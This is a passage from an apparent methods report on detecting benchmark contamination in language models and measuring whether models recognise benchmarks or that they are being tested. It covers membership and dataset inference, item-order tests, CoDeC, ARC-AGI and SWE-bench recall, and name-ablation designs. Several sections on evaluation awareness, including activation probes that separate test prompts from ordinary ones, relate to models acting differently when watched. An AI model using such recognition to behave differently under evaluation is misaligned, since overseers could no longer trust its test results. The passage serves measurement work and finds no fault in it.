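Fu and colleagues got similar results with other models and measures. For texts from pretraining, the AUROC in the domains they report in most detail ranged from 0.47 to 0.59. Texts from fine-tuning were sometimes much easier to detect. The best measure reached 0.99 on one medical dataset but only 0.60 on another. Detection may therefore work better when a developer has fine-tuned a model on a benchmark's training questions, as with Molmo, than when the questions were scattered through a web-sized collection.

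### Dataset inference

A signal that provides almost no information about one item can still be informative over a thousand. Suppose a measure flags 55 percent of the items a model trained on and 50 percent of those it did not. Among 1,000 items of each kind, the tester would expect 550 flags against 500, and chance would produce a gap that large in only about one comparison in 80.

Dataset inference applies this reasoning to a whole dataset. In the version by Maini and colleagues, the tester needs a suspect set, which the developer may have used in training, and a comparable held-out set, which the developer cannot have used. The test then has these steps:

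1. Divide both sets into two parts, A and B.
2. Compute 52 membership scores for every text in the A parts. Many of the scores are variants of one another.
3. Fit a linear formula that weights the scores so as to tell suspect texts from held-out ones. Different scores work for different kinds of text, so the weights have to come from the data.
4. Apply the formula to the B parts and use a t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, to check whether the suspect texts look more like training data.

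The weights are fitted on different texts from those used in the final comparison, so a chance fit in step 3 can't by itself produce a positive result. The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had not trained on the suspect set.

Maini and colleagues tried the method on the Pythia models, whose developers trained them on the Pile, a public collection with a documented held-out portion. Using 1,000 training texts and 1,000 held-out texts, the method gave a p-value below 0.1, and often far below, for the largest Pythia model on all 20 parts of the Pile. When both sets of texts came from the held-out portion, the p-value was never that low, even though a threshold of 0.1 allows a false alarm for one clean dataset in ten.

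For benchmarks, the main obstacle is finding a held-out set that comes from the same source as the suspect set and has never been public. A benchmark's makers may have one if they wrote all the questions together and published only some of them, but an outside tester usually doesn't. Newly written questions are a risky substitute because they may differ from the old ones in topic, wording or difficulty. The test could then detect that difference instead of whether the model was trained on the suspect set, as Min-K% detected the date of Wikipedia articles.

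The method also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that needs only the output text. The tester fine-tunes the model on part of the dataset and measures how much its output changes on the rest. The change is larger when the dataset was in the original training data. This requires a provider that lets customers fine-tune its models. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) offers another text-only method, but it does not work if the developer trained on fewer than half of the samples. That could easily happen with a benchmark whose questions reached the training data through scattered web pages.

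### The order of the items

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to detect contamination without a held-out set. Most benchmarks are lists of separate questions in an arbitrary order, so there is no reason for a model that has never seen the list to assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. But a model trained on the questions in their published order may have learned which question follows which, making that order more probable.

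The test splits the list into r shards, or runs of neighbouring items, and computes for each shard

s = log p(published order) − average of log p(shuffled orders)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the items as one continuous text. A t-test then checks whether the average of s over all the shards is above zero. Oren and colleagues prove that, for a dataset of independent items, the rate of false alarms approaches whatever level the tester chooses. The simpler approach of ranking the published order of the whole list against m shuffled versions can't give a p-value below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would take an impossible number of shuffles.

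To check how sensitive the test is to contamination, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, most of about 1,000 items. They included each set between 1 and 100 times. The p-values were close to zero for sets with ten or more copies, and the test sometimes detected a set that appeared only twice. They also ran the test on four public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination.

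The result for the public models is weaker than it looks, because the test detects only memorisation of the items' order. It misses training on shuffled items or on web pages that quote a few questions on their own. The test also assumes that the published order is arbitrary, which Fu and colleagues doubt for coding and reasoning benchmarks. If a benchmark lists its problems from easy to hard, a model might assign that order a higher probability without having trained on the list, and the test would give a false alarm. Benchmark makers can avoid this by shuffling the items before they publish them.

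### Adding examples from the same benchmark

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) describe a newer test, CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*. It measures how a model's predictions on one benchmark item change after it reads another. A model that has not trained on GSM8K will normally predict one of its problems better after reading another, because it has learned something about their style. A model that has trained on GSM8K already knows the style, and the extra problem can interfere with what it has memorised.

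For each item x, the tester computes

Δ(x) = average log-probability of x after another item − average log-probability of x alone

The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which Δ is negative, meaning the extra item made the prediction worse. The model doesn't have to answer anything. According to Zawalski and colleagues, 100 items are enough for a stable score.

They tested the method on models with public training data, where it distinguished datasets in the training data from later ones with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 to 0.896 for three older methods. They treat scores above 80 percent as a warning of contamination, scores below 60 percent as no evidence of it, and scores in between as ambiguous. They also recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark, because a very varied dataset can score up to 60 percent in models that were not trained on it.

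Zawalski and colleagues then applied CoDeC to about 40 models with undisclosed or only partly disclosed training data. Their GSM8K results are the most informative, because the developers of Qwen2.5, a family of Chinese open models, had stated that they trained on GSM8K's training split and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test split. The table shows some of the scores, with Pythia as a reference because its training data predates GSM8K.

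| Model | Training split | Test split |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 5 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 99 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 45 | 11 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 96 | 57 |

Zawalski and colleagues take the gap between the two splits in Qwen2.5 as confirmation that CoDeC works and that the developers' filtering succeeded. That seems right, but Qwen2.5 72B scored only 45 on a split that its developers say they used, which counts as no evidence of contamination under the recommended thresholds. Larger models may rely less on memory, as Zawalski and colleagues suggest, but a tester who didn't know the history would have wrongly concluded that the model hadn't seen the split.

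A low CoDeC score on the test split doesn't rule out that the model has learned the benchmark's label conventions, so it is worth running CoDeC on the training split too. A model that has trained on thousands of GSM8K problems should know how the answers look, yet the smallest Qwen2.5 model scored 99 on the training split and 24 on test problems in the same style. Here CoDeC seems to have detected familiarity with particular questions more than with the benchmark's conventions. But when Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model on questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the score also rose for MMLU questions outside the fine-tuning set. Recent, concentrated training may leave a more general trace than the same material mixed into a huge collection.

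False alarms are also possible. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024, scored 62 on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest held the following year. Some of that score may be noise, since the contest has only 30 problems. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99 on every dataset. Zawalski and colleagues attribute this to its heavy training for chat and reasoning, because it tended to end the text or switch to dialogue even when the added context was identical to the item. They have no remedy yet, and the problem could affect other reasoning models.

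Adding labels such as "Question:" that were absent in training lowers the score even for datasets the model was trained on, so Zawalski and colleagues advise using only text that was certain to appear in training, such as the bare question.

### Models that return only text

CoDeC, the order test and the original form of dataset inference all need probabilities. For a model that returns only text, testers have to use methods closer to Golchin and Surdeanu's. In *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026) compared four such methods on six models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used passages from scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, some older than the models' training cutoffs and some newer. The tasks included continuing a passage, filling in a missing name, and picking the original passage from among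 paraphrases. Several of the prompts gave the source's title, much as a guided instruction names a dataset.

No method did much better than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.57. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the original passage for 92 percent of the older papers, but also for 82 percent of the papers it could not have read, so the first figure alone is not strong evidence of memory. A capable model can often identify the genuine version from a title and the quality of the writing.

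Janicki and colleagues found the clearest sign of memory when they hid all the names in a passage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet restored 46 percent of them in older papers and 36 percent in newer ones. Without the newer papers for comparison, a tester could not have told how much of the 46 percent was skill.

These results may be too pessimistic for famous benchmarks. Janicki and colleagues could only assume that the older papers were in the training data, and a passage from the middle of a paper appears far less often on the web than a GSM8K problem. They also did not compare prompts with and without the title, so they did not measure what the title contributed.

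A model may also refuse a request for exact text, and a refusal is not evidence that the items were absent from its training data. Golchin and Surdeanu also tried an earlier test that asks a model to write out the first items of a dataset. GPT-4 never did so, probably because of safeguards against reproducing copyrighted material.

### What a result allows a tester to conclude

Fu and colleagues sorted the assumptions behind published detection methods into eight kinds and concluded that six can fail. The other two depend on conditions so specific that they are hard to evaluate. A tester should therefore try a method on cases where the answer is known before relying on it. For Qwen2.5, the method should detect the GSM8K training split and find nothing for questions written after the training cutoff. If it fails on either, its result on the benchmark in question has little value.

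If a method that passes these checks gives a positive result, the model has probably read the benchmark or something very like it. What this means for the score depends on the split. Training splits are meant for training, so a positive result there means that the score measures ability after practice on this kind of question. A positive result on the test split is more serious, because the model may have recalled some of the answers. Neither result shows how many points the exposure added. A p-value of one in a billion is stronger evidence of exposure than one in a hundred, but it does not mean that the score is more inflated.

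A negative result supports a weaker conclusion. After a negative order test, for instance, a tester can say that the model shows no sign of having memorised the published list in order, and that the same test reliably detected ten copies in a much smaller model. The tester can't say that the score is free of contamination. The name ablation is still needed, because guideline contamination leaves no items for these tests to find.

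None of these methods checks directly whether a model knows a label convention. The simplest way to check is to give the model the benchmark's name, without any items, and ask what form the answers take and how the grader treats doubtful cases. Correct details that nobody could guess, such as GSM8K's four hash marks before the final number, show that the name can lead the model to recall the benchmark's rules. A wrong reply is weaker evidence that the model doesn't know the rules, since it may follow rules it can't describe.

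## Checking whether the model recognises the benchmark without being told

A model that has learned a benchmark's rules needs a cue for when to apply them. The benchmark's name is one cue, which a tester can delete, but the questions themselves may be another. If so, comparing scores with and without the name can miss most of the effect of recognition, so the tester first needs to know how often the model recognises the benchmark without the name. Sometimes the model's written reasoning shows that it has recognised the benchmark before anyone asks.

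### The colours of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that test whether a model can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Each example is a pair of grids. The model has to find the rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values. People usually see the values as coloured squares, while a language model gets them as rows of integers. The benchmark's pairing of colours with integers, such as green with 3 and magenta with 6, is an arbitrary convention.

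ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think with software that mentioned neither the benchmark nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning contained the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC uses the same colours for those numbers. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) infer that the model's training data contained enough ARC material for it to recognise the benchmark from the layout of the integers alone.

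Coincidence is an unlikely explanation. A model that picked two different colours at random from a list of ten would match both of ARC's only once in 90 tries. But a model can recognise the format without having seen the particular puzzle. ARC Prize bases its official scores on unpublished puzzles, and Chollet and colleagues argue that a model can overfit even those if they closely resemble the public ones it trained on. They believe this is now happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though they can't tell whether developers intended it.

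They also believe it helps models solve the puzzles, but they could not work out by how much. The colour names need not help at all, since the answer is a grid of integers. Recognition could help in other ways, for instance by leading the model to try kinds of rule common in the public puzzles. Measuring that benefit would require comparing scores on the same puzzles with and without the features that identify the benchmark.

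The evidence also rests on one published excerpt, with no count of how often such reasoning occurs. The two versions of the benchmark share a format, so the colours can't show which one the model recognised. A useful control would be a grid of integers from another source, such as a board-game position. If the model used ARC's colours there too, any small grid of digits would be enough to trigger its ARC-style reasoning.

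Testers can look for similar signs on other benchmarks. They list words, symbols and conventions that are typical of the benchmark but absent from the prompt, such as GSM8K's four hash marks, and search for them in the model's reasoning and answers on both benchmark and control questions. The search usually has to be automatic because reasoning can be very long. Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote 138,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a single ARC puzzle. Finding no signs is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the benchmark, since it can recognise a test without writing that it has.

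According to an OECD incident record, Claude Opus 4.6 identified BrowseComp, a benchmark of how well models find information on the web, without being told its name. The *System Card* (2026) from Anthropic, the model's developer, lowered the model's multi-agent score from 86.81 to 86.57 percent after a closer check for unintended solutions. This correction does not cover any other effect of recognising the test.

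### Naming the faulty file in SWE-bench

On SWE-bench Verified, a model normally searches a project's code to find the fault. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) instead gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only the project's name and the text of the problem report, and asked which file needed fixing. An answer was correct if it exactly matched the path of a file that the gold patch changed. OpenAI's o3 was right on 76 percent of the 500 items, and the other nine models on 60 to 73 percent.

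A programmer who knows one of these projects well could often guess the file too, so the 76 percent means little without a comparison. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on other tasks. The table shows o3's results in percent. The last column leaves out tasks whose description contains a file path or an import statement, a line of code that can reveal where a file is.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | All tasks | Without paths or imports |
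|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 76 | 70 |
| Other tasks from the full SWE-bench | 200 | 69 | 63 |
| Mostly newer tasks from the same projects | 217 | 59 | 50 |
| Tasks from popular projects outside SWE-bench | 245 | 55 | 47 |

These figures come from the study's charts. The text gives the best result on outside projects as 53 percent, but the chart shows 55 percent for o3 and 56 percent for Claude 4 Opus.

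The most useful comparison is between SWE-bench Verified and the newer tasks, because general knowledge of a project should help with both. The 17-point gap is too large to be chance, and Liang and colleagues attribute it to memory of particular items. Some of the gap could also arise because projects add and rename files over time, so a model's knowledge of file locations may be out of date for newer tasks.

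The 7-point gap between SWE-bench Verified and the rest of SWE-bench is weaker evidence. The second group has only 200 tasks, so chance could produce a gap nearly that large. OpenAI also had engineers remove tasks with vague descriptions when it created SWE-bench Verified, and a clear description makes the file easier to name. The outside projects, which include NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, may contain more files, which would make the right one harder to guess. Liang and colleagues don't report the file counts.

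Liang and colleagues also ran two tests in which models wrote code. In the first, they deleted the functions that the gold patch had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the problem report, the functions' names and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in the model's code that also appeared in the real code. For Claude 4 Opus, this overlap was 34.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2 percent on the newer tasks and 13.9 percent on the outside projects. In the second test, models saw only the code just before each change. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6 percent of the items, and seven other models did so in 11.7 to 21.4 percent. This test was run only on SWE-bench Verified, so we don't know how often a model would produce an exact match on unfamiliar tasks, where a passage may be short and easy to guess.

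These results are evidence of item recall and of familiarity with the projects, but they don't show that a model recognised SWE-bench. The fixes became part of the projects' public code, so a model could learn them from any later copy without reading about the benchmark. Every file-naming prompt also gave the project's name, and the researchers did not vary it. The study doesn't measure how often a model identifies the benchmark or how many points that adds.

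In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for recall more directly by revealing each SWE-bench Verified item in stages. A model first saw the item number and a few pieces of the problem description. After each round, human experts checked whether its reply contained details of the task that the prompts had not yet revealed. Every model recalled such details for more than 65 percent of the items, and parts of the fix or its tests for more than 18 percent.

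The 65 percent probably overstates recall of the benchmark, because naming an affected file or function was enough to count. The models Liang and colleagues tested named the right file for about half of the tasks outside SWE-bench, so ordinary knowledge of popular projects could explain many of the cases in the 65 percent. Such knowledge is less likely to explain the 18 percent, although Chen and colleagues had no fresh items for comparison. The prompt included the item number from the start, so the experiment measures recall with that cue and doesn't show whether a model would recognise the item without it.

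### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. One reason was that 59.4 percent of the 138 problems its engineers reviewed had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. The other was contamination. When OpenAI questioned three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of them could reproduce parts of some items.

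Given a fragment of a problem report about user logins, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the gold patch had added. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a code comment that the gold patch had removed. Both prompts contained the item number, as in the Gemini example. The Claude prompt did not name SWE-bench, but a number such as `astropy__astropy-13236` could identify both the benchmark and the item. These cases show that the models had memorised some items, but not whether they would have recognised the benchmark from an ordinary problem report.

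The two reasons for dropping the benchmark are connected, because a model that has learned a detail has an advantage over one that has to solve the problem from scratch when a test requires that detail and the description leaves it out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. A tester can use such tasks as a further check. Repeated success on them suggests that the model has learned information that isn't in the prompt, although it doesn't show where the model learned it.

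OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same kind of questioning had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Some of these have tests that enforce details the task descriptions don't state, so a model that learned those tasks in future could gain the same advantage.

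### Asking whether it is a test

A more direct method is to show a model some text and ask it where the text came from. According to Li and colleagues, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness in 2025. Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked nine leading models to tell them apart. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps.

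For EvalDetectBench, Li and colleagues kept this approach but worded the questions more carefully. They assembled 20 questions with two possible answers each, including four from Needham and colleagues, and used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best set of up to five for each model. A transcript's score was the share of those questions on which the model's answer indicated a test. Using the same questions for every model, as Needham and colleagues had done, lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08 for some models.

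Different questions about the same transcripts can also produce opposite answers. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether transcripts from SWE-bench and GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, came from a benchmark or from real use. It nearly always answered that they came from a benchmark. When they asked whether the motive was to complete a practical task or to measure a model, it nearly always chose the practical task. The question about origin is closer to what a tester needs here, but a model can answer it correctly without identifying the benchmark.

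The replies in a transcript can mislead a model too. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues had six models judge ordinary-use transcripts that the same six had written. Which model wrote the transcript explained 11.25 percent of the variation in the scores, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like ordinary use. Showing the model only the questions is therefore a better test of whether they give a benchmark away.

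Formatting causes a similar problem. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 open models, and the best AUROC was 0.714 on ordinary transcripts. It fell to 0.622 on prompts from a 2026 study by Devbunova, which presents both test questions and ordinary requests in benchmark format and in casual wording.

But a poor answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the information. When Nayan and colleagues reworded prompts from another test, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B fell from 57.5 to 33.8 percent. They also trained a simple classifier on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. After the rewording, the classifier still separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The activations therefore contained information that the model's answers did not reflect, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information when solving a problem.

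All of these measurements concern whether a model recognises that it is being tested, not whether that recognition changes its behaviour. A tester has to ask a different question to learn whether the model knows which test it is taking.

### Asking which test it is

A tester can turn the same method into a multiple-choice question about the source. For GSM8K, the wrong options might include SVAMP and ASDiv, two other collections of arithmetic word problems. The options have to be similar, because a model could pick GSM8K out of a list of law and chemistry exams just because the question involves arithmetic. They also all have to be familiar to the model, because it will rarely choose an unfamiliar one, and the rate expected from guessing will then no longer be one in five. The tester can check this beforehand by asking the model to describe each benchmark.

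The identification test then has four steps:

1. Draw 200 items at random from the benchmark and 200 from each of four similar ones. Add 200 fresh items that match the benchmark's usual length, wording and difficulty.
2. Put all the items into the same plain template, without names, item numbers, standard headers or answer marks.
3. Show the model one item at a time, each in a new conversation, and ask which of the five benchmarks it comes from. Shuffle the options each time, in case the model favours a position in the list.
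4. For each group of items, count how often the model chooses the benchmark under study.

The fresh items have no correct option, and the model should not be told this. They are a control, because the model can't remember them but may still recognise their style. If it assigns them to the benchmark as often as it does the real items, style or format is enough to explain its choices. The items from the other four benchmarks are a second control, for a model that tends to choose a famous name whatever the item.

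The fresh items are the hardest part to get right. If they are more formal than the originals, or use more recent names and prices, the model may choose another benchmark because of those differences, and the tester will wrongly attribute the change in its answers to memory of the originals. To guard against this, the tester can train a simple program to tell the two groups apart by short sequences of words, like the program that guessed the source of treebank sentences. If the program succeeds, the fresh items need rewriting.

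A plain template shows whether the model can recognise the benchmark from the questions alone. Repeating the test with the benchmark's normal template, with only the name deleted, also shows what the model can infer under the conditions that produce the score. If the model identifies the benchmark much more often with the normal template, something in the layout is acting as an identity cue, and a name ablation that keeps the layout will leave that cue in both runs.

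The question itself contains the benchmark's name, so these runs must be separate from the ones that produce the score.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, three models take the identification test, and each assigns 88 of the benchmark's 200 items (44 percent) to the right source. Random guessing would get about 40 right (20 percent) and would practically never reach 88. The controls show that the three results have different explanations.

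| Items assigned to the benchmark under study | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own 200 items | 88 (44%) | 88 (44%) | 88 (44%) |
| 200 fresh items | 86 (43%) | 50 (25%) | 88 (44%) |
| 800 items from the other four benchmarks | 96 (12%) | 96 (12%) | 352 (44%) |

Model C chooses the benchmark's name equally often whatever text it is given, so it is biased toward the name and has not recognised the benchmark. Without the controls, a tester would have concluded that it could identify the benchmark.

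Model A can tell the benchmark from similar ones, but it attributes newly written items to the benchmark as often as real ones, so the cue is the format or style of the questions. This is still a concern because a model that recognises the style can apply the benchmark's label conventions to any question written in it. Testing on new items would then not remove the effect of recognition from the score.

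Model B assigns the real items to the benchmark 19 percentage points more often than the fresh ones, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 9 points, which suggests that it has memorised some of the questions. For Model A, the difference is 1 point with a margin of about 10, so it may also have memorised some items. Halving the margin would take four times as many items.

The 44 percent includes lucky guesses. If the model truly identifies a share r of the items and chooses the benchmark at rate g on the rest, the share it gets right is

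a = r + (1 − r) × g

which gives r = (a − g) / (1 − g). With a = 0.44 and g = 0.20, r is 0.30. Models A and B would therefore identify the benchmark on about 30 percent of its items, the same rate as the model in the earlier example when it had not seen the name. Adding the name could raise identification by at most 70 percentage points.

The guessing rate g is uncertain. Models A and B attributed only 12 percent of the items from neighbouring benchmarks to this benchmark, and setting g to 12 percent raises r to 0.36. But the models may have recognised that some of those items came from other benchmarks, in which case 12 percent is too low an estimate of g.

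To isolate the effect of recognition on the score, the tester has to change the cues while keeping the items the same. Comparing a model's accuracy on items it identified with its accuracy on the rest would mix recognition with difficulty, because the items it identifies may be the most widely circulated ones, and those may also be easier.

A model may also recognise more when asked than while solving a problem. Li and colleagues treat direct questioning as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, because a model that can't identify a benchmark when asked is unlikely to notice it unprompted. Nayan and colleagues' results from internal activations suggest that the limit isn't strict. To find evidence of recognition during the scored runs, a tester has to look in the model's reasoning for signs like ARC's colours.

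## Running the same questions with and without the name

If a name ablation changes only the name, any change in score larger than chance would produce must come from the name. The test takes little effort to run, but researchers have rarely published one. The clearest example is in an appendix to a study of how well language models predict numbers.

### The Friedman experiment

Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, gave models 50 examples of inputs with their outputs, then asked for the output that went with a new input. Some of the data came from three functions that the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 1991 as tests for prediction methods. In the first, the output is

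y = 10 sin(π x₀x₁) + 20(x₂ − 0.5)² + 10x₃ + 5x₄ + noise

The model doesn't see this formula. It sees only numbers labelled "Feature 0", "Feature 1" and so on, and has to estimate y.

To check for contamination, Vacareanu and colleagues ran these tasks with and without the function's name. Both prompts asked for the best estimate of "Output" and no other text. The only difference was that one prompt added the name in brackets after "Output", as in "(Friedman #1)". The table shows the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the estimate and the true output, so lower is better.

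| Model | Friedman #1, without → with name | Friedman #2, without → with name | Friedman #3, without → with name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.798 → 2.820 | 32.787 → 39.086 | 0.102 → 0.089 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.002 → 1.933 | 6.374 → 5.435 | 0.070 → 0.074 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2.192 → 2.118 | 5.375 → 11.332 | 0.088 → 0.095 |

Paired t-tests on the nine comparisons gave two p-values below 0.05, both on Friedman #3. GPT-4 did better with the name (p = 0.045) and Claude 3 Sonnet did worse (p = 0.018). But even if the name has no effect, nine independent tests will produce at least one p-value below 0.05 more than a third of the time. Neither result was significant after Vacareanu and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The simplest correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which raises 0.018 to 0.16.

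Claude 3 Sonnet's error on Friedman #2 also doubled when the prompt included the name. Vacareanu and colleagues traced this mostly to one estimate that was more than 300 away from the true value. If they used 100 runs here, as in their main experiments, that estimate alone added at least 3 to the average.

The researchers find no substantial evidence that knowing the name affects performance. That conclusion is reasonable for these tasks, but it is weak evidence about most benchmarks. The Friedman functions have formulas, not label conventions such as rules about commas or pronouns that the name could bring to mind. Models were also very unlikely to recall specific items, since the researchers generated the data at random. The name could have helped a model remember the formula, but the model then had to calculate a sine or a square root without writing down any working.

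The experiment could also have missed a fairly large effect. Errors on Friedman #2 varied so much between runs that a 19 percent rise in GPT-4's average error was not statistically significant.

### The nearest experiments on text benchmarks

No later study appears to add or remove the name of a text benchmark or its split and report ordinary models' accuracy on its questions. The nearest experiment is in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, where Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) deleted the subject from MMLU's usual instruction, which introduces multiple-choice questions "about anatomy" or another subject. They tested 11 models on all 14,042 questions. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models' scores changed by between −0.60 and +0.31 points. With examples, the range was −0.09 to +0.46.

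These changes are small compared with the 3 to 25 points the same models lost when rare symbols replaced the answer letters A to D. However, the rest of the header stayed in place, and its wording is a well-known sign of MMLU. The experiment tests the effect of naming the subject, but doesn't show what naming the benchmark would do.

In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to estimate how many of a benchmark's questions another AI system would answer correctly. Their normal prompt included sample questions but not the benchmark's name, and adding the name barely changed the error in its estimates. Shan and colleagues note that the sample questions may already have revealed the benchmark. Forecasting another system's score is also a different task from answering the questions.

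Other studies removed names along with other cues. *MLE-bench* (2024) tests machine-learning engineering on 75 contests from the Kaggle website. It rewrote every contest description to remove the contest's name, all references to Kaggle and all unnecessary text. GPT-4o, using an agent program called AIDE, earned medals in 8.5 percent of contests with the original descriptions and 8.4 percent with the rewritten ones. The shorter text may have made the tasks clearer, which could have hidden a loss from removing the names. *DMCD* (2026), a study of finding causes in data, removed dataset names, renamed the variables and rephrased their descriptions, and found no evidence that memory of the benchmarks drove its results. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which asks models to judge research proposals, masked the names of methods, not of a benchmark, and its results moved by about one percentage point.

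Together, these results make it less likely that names have a large effect on every kind of task. But an effect is most likely when a model has learned a benchmark's unusual label conventions under the benchmark's name, and nobody seems to have run the ablation in that case. Zhou and colleagues' entity-recognition model would be a good candidate.

### Five versions of the prompt

Comparing a prompt that has the name with one that doesn't is not enough to isolate the name's effect, because any added text can change a score. When Alzahrani and colleagues changed "Answer:" to "Correct Answer:" in prompts without examples, scores changed by −0.39 to +1.38 points, a wider range than when they deleted the subject. A good test therefore runs every item in several versions of the prompt, called arms.

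The entity-recognition dataset MultiNERD is a useful example because, unlike ACE05, it doesn't count pronouns as mentions of people. The five arms for a test on MultiNERD could begin like this:

| Arm | Sentence before each item |
|---|---|
| No name | None |
| Neutral sentence | "This sentence is from an English text." |
| Invented name | "This sentence is from the Corvane dataset." |
| Similar benchmark | "This sentence is from the ACE05 dataset." |
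| True name | "This sentence is from the MultiNERD dataset." |

The score difference between the neutral sentence and no sentence shows the effect of extra text alone. The difference between the invented name and the neutral sentence shows the effect of saying that the item comes from a dataset, which may suggest to the model that it is taking a test.

The most important comparison is between the true name and the invented one. Both prompts say the item comes from a named dataset, but the model can have learned only about the real one. The invented name must not hint at the task, as the made-up quiz website in Gao and colleagues' experiment did. The tester should ask the model beforehand what it knows about "Corvane", and preferably use several invented names in case one has an accidental association.

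Comparing scores under the true name, MultiNERD, with scores under the name ACE05 shows how much of the effect is specific to MultiNERD. Both names may help equally on items where the two benchmarks' rules agree.

A tester who can run only two versions of the prompt should compare the benchmark's true name with an invented one to find out whether the model has learned anything associated with the true name. To estimate how much a published score would change if the prompt left the name out, the tester should compare the true name with no name instead.

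The arms must differ only in whether the prompt names the benchmark. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) shows how badly a second difference can mislead. It re-examines SycEval, a benchmark of sycophancy (a model's tendency to give in when a user objects). On one set of mathematics problems, SycEval had reported that models gave in more often when the objection came in advance than when it came during the conversation. But only the advance objections named a specific alternative answer. When both kinds of objection named one, the result reversed for two of the three models in the new experiment, by 14.3 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 33.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

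### Errors that follow the wrong name

The ACE05 arm can provide the most convincing evidence in the test. If the name works by making the model recall label conventions, the wrong name should cause specific, predictable errors. For example, a model told that a MultiNERD sentence comes from ACE05 should start labeling pronouns as people.

In this invented example, a tester picks 200 MultiNERD sentences that contain a pronoun referring to a person, and 200 others on which the two datasets' rules agree.

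| Arm | Sentences in which the model labels the pronoun (of 200) | Correct answers where the rules agree (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| No name | 30 | 163 |
| Neutral sentence | 31 | 162 |
| Invented name | 32 | 164 |
| ACE05 | 104 | 162 |
| MultiNERD | 8 | 165 |

Adding the name "ACE05" to the prompt more than triples the number of labelled pronouns and barely changes the results on the other sentences. The simplest explanation is that the model has learned ACE05's rule and applies it when the prompt includes the name. Greater effort or a longer prompt would not explain this pattern. Neither would confusion, because a confused model should also do worse on the other sentences.

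A wrong name can also reveal an effect when the true name adds nothing because the model already recognises MultiNERD from its sentences. The name "ACE05" may still make the model depart from the rules it would otherwise follow. But an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the conventions, because it may rely more on the sentence than on the name.

The shift towards ACE05 shows that a name can switch the model from one set of rules to another. The size of the shift doesn't measure score inflation, because following ACE05's rules is a sensible response to being told that the sentence comes from ACE05. The tester still needs the true-name arm to see how many points the name adds to the real score.

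Before running anything, the tester should list the items on which the conventions conflict and the answer each convention predicts. A tester with enough freedom to choose afterwards can make almost any set of errors seem to follow some benchmark's convention.

### Comparing the answers item by item

Because every item appears in every arm, the tester can compare the answers in pairs. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 items with the invented name and again with the true name:

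| | Right with true name | Wrong with true name |
|---|---|---|
| Right with invented name | 664 | 36 |
| Wrong with invented name | 60 | 240 |

The score rises from 70.0 to 72.4 percent. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, ignores the 904 items whose result stayed the same. If the true name made no difference, each of the other 96 should be as likely to change in one direction as in the other. With b items becoming right and c becoming wrong, the statistic is

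(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 36)² / (60 + 36) = 576 / 96 = 6.0

The p-value is about 0.014, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain is about 0.5 to 4.3 points. The name probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

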